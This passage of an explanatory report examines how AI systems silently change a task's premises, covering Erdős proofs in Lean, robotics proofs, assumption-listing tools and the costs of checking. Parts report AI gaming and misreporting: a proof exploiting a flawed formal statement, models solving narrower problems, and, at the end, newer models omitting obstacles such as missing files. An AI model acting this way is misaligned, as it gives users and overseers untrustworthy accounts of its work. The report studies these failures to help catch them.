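The second line now states that for every *n* there is some *p* for which *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. The third line proves this by using *p* = 3 for every *n*. The proof is correct because 3 and 5 are prime, but it doesn't show that there are infinitely many such pairs. If the statement also required *n* < *p*, Lean would reject the proof, because 3 isn't larger than every *n*.

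A missing condition also explains an early AI success on one of the many problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem would first have to confirm that the formal statement was right.

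Less than three hours later, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied in the same thread that the proof was correct but that Aristotle had solved the easier of Erdős's two versions of the question. The proof did not appear to resolve the harder version, from the original paper. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had omitted a key condition, without which the problem follows from a known result. Bloom suspected that Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997, but called this speculation.

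Aristotle didn't change a premise, as with the shop owner's wrong holiday date, because it proved the statement it was given. People introduced the change when they announced that AI had solved "Problem 124", a name that covers both the easier and harder versions. Readers could trust the proof and still wrongly believe that AI had solved the harder one.

Other Erdős problems have caused similar trouble:

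- For Problem 480, as the mathematical physicist John Baez notes, Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on an error in the formal statement.
- The wording of Problem 728 was vague, and nobody could be sure that the first AI proof settled the version Erdős intended. AI later resolved the problem fully, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).
- Part of Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another. Under a third, it is still open.

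The problem extends beyond a few odd cases. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 open Erdős problems. Graders judged 137 candidate solutions fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Yet *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the team counted only 13 problems as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. That gap is consistent with Feng and colleagues' warning that many of the problem statements are easy to misread, and that an expert therefore has to judge whether even a formally verified proof answers the intended question.

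Asher (2026) started a thread about this work, *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, in which Kevin Barreto recalled pushing to have the solutions translated into Lean. The idea failed because of the effort needed to verify that the translated statements were right. Another participant pointed out that Erdős often left assumptions unwritten, so his words alone don't always determine the problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problem statements in advance for FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open problems. The checker accepts a proof only if its statement and every definition the statement uses exactly match a trusted copy. This prevents an AI system from swapping in an easier problem. The trusted copy could still be wrong, so Bloom read all 18 statements that an AI pipeline had translated for the benchmark. Where Erdős's wording could be read as several different questions, Adamczewski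 and Bloom used the one Bloom thought best captured the spirit of the problem.

None of this is a reason to doubt AI proofs of famous results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, all with proofs checked in Lean. Many specialists can quickly tell whether the formal statement of a well-known problem is the right one. Problem 124 was obscure, and even Bloom had only copied it onto the website and moved on.

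Most mathematical arguments in other fields never reach a proof checker. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on working out and proving how much worse a robot's route could be than the best possible one. Such proofs often assume that going straight from A to C is never worse than going through B. That is true for distance on flat ground, but not for battery use if the straight path crosses a steep hill.

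The researchers took 34 tasks from published robotics papers. An AI judge sorted the errors in the failed proofs. The table shows the totals for three kinds of error across the four models, and a proof can contain more than one. A lemma is a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one.

| Error | Task only | With the key lemmas | With the lemmas and the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted an unsupported assumption | 61 | 45 | 45 |
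| Solved a narrower or irrelevant problem | 56 | 31 | 9 |
| Omitted or contradicted a condition | 106 | 82 | 57 |

Yang and colleagues class all three as hallucinations, but their counts are also some of the most direct for changed premises outside software. Some of the changes may not have been silent, since a proof can state that it assumes flat ground. Extra information mostly kept the models on the right problem but did much less to stop them from adding assumptions, perhaps because a model given the conclusion can still assume whatever it needs to reach it. The models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

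### What eventually exposes the error

| Work | What could expose a changed premise | Why it may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The forecast turns out wrong | Other causes can explain the miss |
| Analysis of past data | Someone repeats it with another measure | The first answer is also true |
| Medical summary | The patient's record or condition contradicts it | Busy staff may read only the summary |
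| Contract review | The parties argue about the clause | The argument may come years later or never |
| Formal proof | A specialist reads the formal statement | Few people know an obscure problem well |

Changed premises are most likely to be noticed in forecasts, because events eventually test them. The staffing firm will at least notice that 1,200 tickets a month go unanswered, even if it blames slow workers or a faulty product. But no future event will contradict the claim that trading volume grew by 6% a year, because it did grow by that much when measured in dollars.

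When only reviewers can expose errors, the number they find can be misleading. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers fields such as patents, litigation and academic peer review, where anyone can submit work and no machine can verify it. If reviewers receive *V* pieces of work, of which a share *p* contains an error, and catch a share *d* of those errors, they find *V* × *p* × *d* errors and miss *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

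Suppose an office receives 1,000 filings a year, 5% contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. They find 40 and miss 10. If AI triples the number of filings, the error rate stays the same, and the overworked reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, they find 30 and miss 120. An institution that judges its safety by the number of errors it finds could easily conclude that it had become safer, although 12 times as many errors now get through. These numbers are invented, and Naito's argument is also theoretical.

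Naito leaves out fields where a machine can verify the work, which would seem to exclude mathematics in Lean. The Erdős problems suggest that it should be partly included, because a computer can check a thousand proofs overnight, but someone like Bloom still has to read the statement of each one.

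## Which checks find a changed premise, and what they cost

To find a changed premise, someone has to compare the work's premises with what the user asked for or meant, as Bloom did with the 18 formal statements. They can do this before the AI system starts, while it works or after it has finished. Every method misses some changes, and the extra work ranges from asking one question to doing the whole job twice.

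### Asking before the work starts

A clarifying question can reveal a gap in a brief before the AI system fills it. If the staffing brief hadn't defined "customer", asking "Do accounts that don't pay count?" would have settled the definition. Clarifying questions help much less when the system departs from something the user has already stated, because there is no apparent gap to prompt a question. The firm's brief already contained the answer, but the system counted all accounts anyway.

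Earlier models usually wrote code instead of asking questions when HumanEvalComm, a benchmark Wu cites, gave them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent requirements. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, that model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask a question while continuing with the parts of the job that don't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't answer, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for a reply before making consequential decisions.

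This seems like the right policy, since a model that asked about everything would not save anyone time. But the model has to guess which premises this user is relying on.

In a pilot with 30 programming tasks, Wu compared questions with a list of the choices a model had made. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that were right) and recall (the share of right items that were listed). If a program contains five implicit assumptions and a model lists four, of which three are real, precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67.

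Questions that a model would ask before coding scored 0.37, and a plain request to list assumptions scored 0.41. Wu's own prompt, which scored 0.59, has the model go through the finished code and name an alternative to each choice. The scoring favours Wu's prompt because it counts only choices that are in the code. Wu didn't test whether a user's answers to the model's questions would have led to better programs.

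### Having the AI state its assumptions

Wu turned that prompt into a tool, AssumptionMiner. It prints a list of assumptions beside the code, each with alternatives and a link to the lines it affects. For the login system that stores passwords with MD5, the list would include MD5 as an assumption and bcrypt, a stronger method, as an alternative. The developer can confirm the assumption or change it. If the developer changes it, the tool rewrites only the linked lines.

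On all 180 tasks, a combination of two open models reached an F1 of 0.816. That score is generous because an entry counted as correct if it was in the same category as an assumption on the reference list. For example, in the function that finds two numbers with a given sum, Wu classifies both returning an empty list and stopping at the first pair as error handling, so a model that reported one could get credit for the other. When the entry also had to describe the same decision, the score fell to 0.66. GPT-4o scored 0.806 under this stricter rule, but it had also written the reference list. All these models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

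Some of the errors would mislead a developer. In one example, the tool's output omitted the fact that the code kept its list of users only in memory and would lose it when the program stopped. In another, the tool reported that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code contained no expiry. A developer who believed this would think the system was safer than it was.

To simulate a developer changing an assumption, Wu also had the tool switch one assumption in each task to its first alternative. The edits came to 24% of the length of the code, compared with 31% when a model edited the whole program in place and 55% when it rewrote the program. But only 83% of the tool's revised programs were valid Python, while every program from the other methods was. The invalid programs usually failed because changing one assumption broke code that implemented another. Valid code can still do the wrong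 thing, so a developer who corrects a premise this way has to test the rest of the program again.

HiddenLens (Singh and colleagues, October 2026) looks for assumptions in written requirements before any code is written. It picks out words that seem underspecified, such as "quickly", and has a language model list the assumptions each one might hide. It then offers an analyst three to five possible answers and inserts the analyst's choice into the sentence. Its F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a tool that searches for a fixed list of vague words. This figure also needs some caution, because the evaluation counted a match when two descriptions shared enough wording, and a language model produced at least some of the reference descriptions.

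Singh and colleagues point out that no word marks where an assumption is missing, yet their tool starts from individual words. For example, "The system shall email every customer" contains no vague word like "quickly", but somebody still has to decide whether "every customer" includes former customers.

The tool itself can change a premise. One of its example requirements is that doctors can "view and update patient records quickly". The rewritten version sets time limits for displaying a record and doesn't mention updating it. In a sample run, the tool turned a sentence about software that lets nurses record their work into a garbled rule that nurses give medication within two minutes of an electronic order. Singh and colleagues write that the rewriting preserves the original intent, but in these cases it didn't. The analyst's approval is supposed to prevent this, though an analyst who is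 choosing between response times may not notice that the requirement no longer covers updating records.

Both tools have a more basic limit, because a model can list only the assumptions it recognises. An AI system that took "customer" to mean "account" without considering the alternative might list "one worker handles 400 tickets" but leave out its definition of "customer". Listing assumptions is therefore better at revealing gaps the model recognised and filled than terms it misread.

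Longer lists of assumptions help only up to a point. Wu argues that missing an assumption is worse than listing a wrong one, which a developer can quickly reject. That is reasonable for a list of four, but Wu's programs averaged 3.8 assumptions in about 11 lines of code, so 1,000 such programs would contain 3,800. Wu compared the tool's lists with reference lists, not with what developers noticed, so the percentages that follow are invented. Suppose a list of four has a 60% chance of including the assumption that matters, and a reader who sees it there recognises it 90% of the time. The method then works in 54% of cases. If a list of 40 includes it 95% of the time but the reader recognises it only 30% of the time, the method works in about 29%.

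Making the reader stop at the important lines might help. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports an experiment on errors in general, in which some added friction made people's reviews of AI-written text more accurate without taking significantly longer. The equivalent for a changed premise would be a form on which the manager has to choose who counts as a customer, instead of a definition printed at the bottom of the page.

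### Choosing which premises to check

Dewar's assumption-based planning offers a way to shorten the list. After identifying the assumptions a plan depends on, the planner asks which of them could plausibly fail. For the staffing forecast, which should give 15 workers, this means replacing one premise at a time with a plausible alternative.

| Premise | Plausible alternative | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
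| A customer is a paying account | A customer is any account | 12 |
| One worker handles 400 tickets a month | 360 tickets | 17 |
| There will be 12,000 paying customers | 11,000 | 14 |
| This month's 4,000 tickets are typical | A typical month has 3,600 | 14 |

The definition changes the answer most, so it should be first on the list. An AI system could do these calculations and show the user the largest changes first. It would still need to come up with the alternatives, so it helps to involve someone who didn't do the work.

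The RAND method also uses "signposts", events that would show the planner that an assumption is failing. The firm expects either 0.5 or 0.4 tickets per customer a month. If its next 1,000 paying customers send 500 tickets a month instead of 400, it will know that 12 workers are too few before all 4,000 new customers have arrived. A signpost won't help with an analysis of past data, such as the trading volume analysis.

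### Comparing the work with the brief

Another method is to restate what the work does and compare that with the request. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of researchers, one respondent routinely checked "if the rewritten text is still semantically equivalent" before accepting AI-edited prose. The comparison can reveal a replaced requirement, a different scope, a redefined term or an answer to a nearby question. It can also reveal a dropped qualification if the checker has the source, such as the paint's data sheet. It can't reveal a gap in the request that the AI filled wrongly unless the checker knows what the user meant.

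A restatement is more useful if it describes the work the AI system did rather than the task it was given. If the manager asks the system to repeat the task, it may correctly answer that a customer is a paying account, even though it counted all 10,000 records. It's better to ask "Which records did you count, and how many were there?" because the manager can compare that number with the 8,000 paying accounts. It's safer still to have someone who sees only the finished work write down the question it answers.

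The check also has to compare the output with the original request. In one of the security failures that Bai and colleagues studied, the reviewing agent compared the code with a plan that no longer included the requirement. Wang and Zhang provide the best measurement of this kind of comparison. Their agents solved about six percentage points more tasks when they first reported their doubtful choices and then compared them with the task description. That figure covers departures from written requirements in code. For other kinds of work, the evidence is mostly people's descriptions of what they do.

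### Testing one premise

A targeted check gives a different result if a particular premise is wrong. Someone can design one by picking a premise, thinking of a plausible alternative and finding a case where the two lead to different answers.

For the staffing forecast, the manager could make up a firm with two tickets and five accounts, four of them paying. The brief's definition counts only paying accounts and gives 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 tickets per customer, while counting all accounts gives 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Putting the made-up firm's numbers into the AI system's spreadsheet would expose the error in a minute or two. If every account were paying, the test would miss the error because both definitions would give the same rate. The manager has to work out the expected answer from the brief, because an answer taken from the spreadsheet would repeat the mistake.

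This method can reveal any form of changed premise, but only if someone suspects that premise. It works even for summaries. For example, the homeowner could ask whether the policy covers a burst pipe after the house has been empty for three months, then look for the answer in the policy. In the coding-agent experiment, most participants who tested a specific requirement went on to repair the defect, as with the refund test, but they first had to think of the right requirement to test.

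Software can suggest the cases. Wu describes TiCoder, a tool that proposes tests for the developer to accept or reject, then uses the answers to rule out programs that don't fit. People may find it easier to answer "Should a customer who pays $30 and gets $30 back have a total of zero?" than to find the fault in the code. Their answer can also reveal an intention they never wrote down.

In a University of Hong Kong article, Fahn and Li argue that companies should move checking to the start of the process in this way. Reading every line made sense when people wrote code at human speed, they say, but it doesn't scale to AI-written code. Effective teams therefore put more work into specifications, tests and the points where programs connect, and employees spend less time producing work and more time defining what counts as correct. With a changed premise, the difficulty lies in that definition,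 and a test based on the wrong reading can make everyone confident in that reading.

### Working out the answer separately

Unlike a targeted check, an independent calculation doesn't require someone to suspect an error first. If the finance colleague had worked from the brief alone, the difference between the two answers, 15 and 12, would have shown that something was wrong.

Comparing lists of premises that two colleagues wrote independently can reveal most forms of changed premise, but not one that both people share. If the brief says "by date" and both take that to mean the order date, their lists will agree even if another date was intended. The check also fails to catch a wrong number of customers if one of them takes that number from the AI system's file.

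The closest evidence is Shi and colleagues' comparison. On the questions the model got wrong, groups without AI help did better than groups with it, but still answered most of those questions incorrectly.

Asking several AI systems the same question takes less effort but is a weaker check. In interviews for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), one student treated agreement between AI answers as a check. Others recounted the figures by hand or went back to the original sources, which are more independent checks. A student who had accepted a wrong answer about tax law concluded that judging such answers requires knowing the field.

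Redoing all the work uses up much of the time the AI system saved. Often it's enough to work out one number that the rest depend on. For example, counting the paying accounts takes a few minutes, and a count of 8,000 shows there is a problem if the forecast uses 10,000.

### Checking before anyone builds on it

The later a check happens, the more work people have to redo. If someone compares the forecast with the brief before the finance colleague approves the budget, they only have to correct one table. If they do it after the personnel department has hired 12 people, the firm has to advertise again and find support staff at short notice. In BOBA, telling agents that something had failed helped them complete more chains of requests, but this relied on tests that already had the right answers.

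A result is worth checking when somebody else is about to use it as a premise. A company can't check every intermediate result, but it can check the definition of "customer" before a second program uses it.

Records of the work make such checks easier. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, totaling more than 50 hours, in which AI agents ran X-ray measurements under one scientist's direction. The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents, so they could trace who had proposed, approved or corrected each step. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant. The study counts only corrected errors, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. The paper also cites research on AI systems that write scientific papers. Auditors in that research often struggled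 to detect failures from the final manuscript but did much better with the code and the full record.

A long record takes longer to read. Luthra and colleagues used an AI model to read theirs, and people and other models labelled samples for comparison.

### Is a 95% correct answer worse than an obvious failure?

People often warn that nearly correct AI answers are the worst kind, as in the title of Berry (2026), *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*. Axios similarly reports that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, while users miss errors in mostly correct summaries.

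"95% right" can mean that 95 out of 100 answers are completely correct, so a user has a 5% chance of getting an answer with an error. It can also mean that every answer contains 20 statements and one of them is wrong. The damage then depends on which statement is wrong, as the wrong count in the staffing forecast shows.

To compare a nearly correct answer with an obvious failure, it helps to calculate the expected loss:

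expected loss = chance of the error × chance that people miss it × damage if they miss it

"Miss" here means nobody catches the error in time to prevent the damage. The table applies this to two invented cases. The 60% is close to the share of silent defects that participants in the coding-agent experiment failed to fix, and the other figures are made up.

| Case | Chance of the error | Chance of missing it | Damage | Expected loss |
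|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing forecast, changed premise | 5% | 60% | €50,000 | €1,500 |
| Staffing forecast, obvious failure | 20% | 1% | €50,000 | €100 |
| Online shop, changed premise | 5% | 60% | €500 | €15 |
| Online shop, obvious failure | 2% | 50% | €10,000 | €100 |

The claim holds in the staffing case. An obvious failure, such as a forecast of minus 12 workers, happens four times as often as a changed premise, but almost nobody would act on it. The changed premise therefore costs 15 times as much on average.

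An obvious failure is safer than a changed premise only if someone sees it while they can still do something about it. That often isn't the case at the online shop, which an AI agent updates overnight. If the agent changes a premise by sorting products by price before tax instead of after, the shop loses a few sales. If the update stops the payment page from opening, anyone who looked would see it, but half the time nobody looks until morning, and by then the shop has lost €10,000.

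The calculation also has to include the AI system's value when it's right. Suppose it saves the staffing firm €400 of an analyst's time per forecast. With an expected loss of €1,500 from changed premises, the firm loses €1,100 per forecast on average if it uses the system without a check. If a ten-minute comparison with the brief costs €10 and reduces the chance of missing the error from 60% to 10%, the expected loss falls to €250 and the firm gains €140 per forecast on average. The advantage over an analyst working by hand is larger still, because the analyst can also misread a brief. The online shop loses only €15 on average from the changed premise, so if its agent also saves €400, a check for that error is hardly worth the trouble, and a way to detect a broken payment page at night would be worth more.

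The economist Frey similarly argues in *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution* that AI can speed up work where errors do little harm and people can easily test the results. Where errors can do serious harm and it's hard to tell whether the work is correct, people spend the time checking it instead.

The person who skips the check may not be the one who has to deal with the errors. *AI Debt*, a conceptual paper, compares unchecked AI output to a loan that someone else often has to repay. At the staffing firm, the manager saves ten minutes and each support worker gets 500 tickets a month. The paper suggests compulsory reviews at set points and rules about when work counts as done, so that the decision to check doesn't depend only on the person who benefits from skipping it.

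### Why checking costs more than it seems to

Ten minutes is a reasonable time to spend comparing one table with one sentence, but most checks are less well defined. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), a republished article, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech describes a "verification burden" on users, who hand part of the work to an AI system but stay responsible for the result and have to make an effort to regain control of it. Another engineer, David Woods, described the same problem with automation in 1985.

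Feigh points out that people who make something usually know when it's finished, or at least good enough. It's less obvious when to stop checking, because a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. A checker who finds an error has to correct it and check again. One who finds nothing has no visible progress to show for the effort, and may come to feel that checking is a waste of time.

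When a check finds nothing, the checker can't tell how likely an error is to remain without knowing what share of errors the check finds. Suppose a forecast has a 5% chance of containing a changed premise, and a check finds 80% of such errors. If the check finds nothing, the remaining chance is 0.05 × 0.2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95), or about 1%. A second, independent check that works equally well lowers it to about 0.2%. The checker can stop when another check would cost more than the loss it would prevent. But redoing the sums finds no changed premises, so the chance is still 5% after the tenth time, even though the checker probably feels much more certain.

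Feigh cites a review of 86 studies which found that people remember what they have produced better than what they have only read, which may put reviewers at a disadvantage. Feigh also cites a study in which an AI system's written reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, and another in which people were less likely to correct an error when correcting it took more work. People may therefore leave a changed premise near the start of a long report uncorrected even after finding it.

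The best-known figure comes from a randomised trial, published in 2025, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Frey attributes the slowdown largely to time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, so the 19% includes more than checking. Coding tools have also improved greatly since then. Feigh cites a study that found productivity gains in office work and notes that this research doesn't establish a universal "tax" on AI use.

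People tend to skip checking when time is short. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) finds that at hackathons, where teams build software in a day or two, checking competes for time with building, debugging and presenting, and seems to be among the steps most likely to be dropped. Participants also couldn't reliably judge AI output in fields they didn't understand. HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) adds that a useful check takes the time of experienced employees, whom a firm has fewest of, and that reviewers will tend to approve whatever they get if their employer rewards speed.

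### What developers ask of their models

Checking would take less time if AI systems reliably disclosed their own changes, because the user could go straight to the changed line. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, quotes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI explained at the time that users and companies that build products on its models can override guidelines, so a company could have its assistant answer without listing assumptions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly an account of how the models already behave and partly a target for training, so a rule in it doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

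Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It shouldn't substitute a different task unless the user asks for one, and if it declines part of a task, it shouldn't deliver a weaker result and pretend otherwise. These rules directly prohibit Claude from knowingly swapping one task for another, but they can't do much when it misreads the task and swaps it by mistake.

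A newer model may disclose less than an older one. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, its new GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. These tests didn't measure changed premises, but an unreported obstacle can easily lead to one. If an agent can't open the file of paying accounts, counts all accounts instead and doesn't mention the missing file, the manager gets a forecast for 12 workers with no sign that anything went wrong. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so it's worth telling an agent to report anything it couldn't find and what it used instead.
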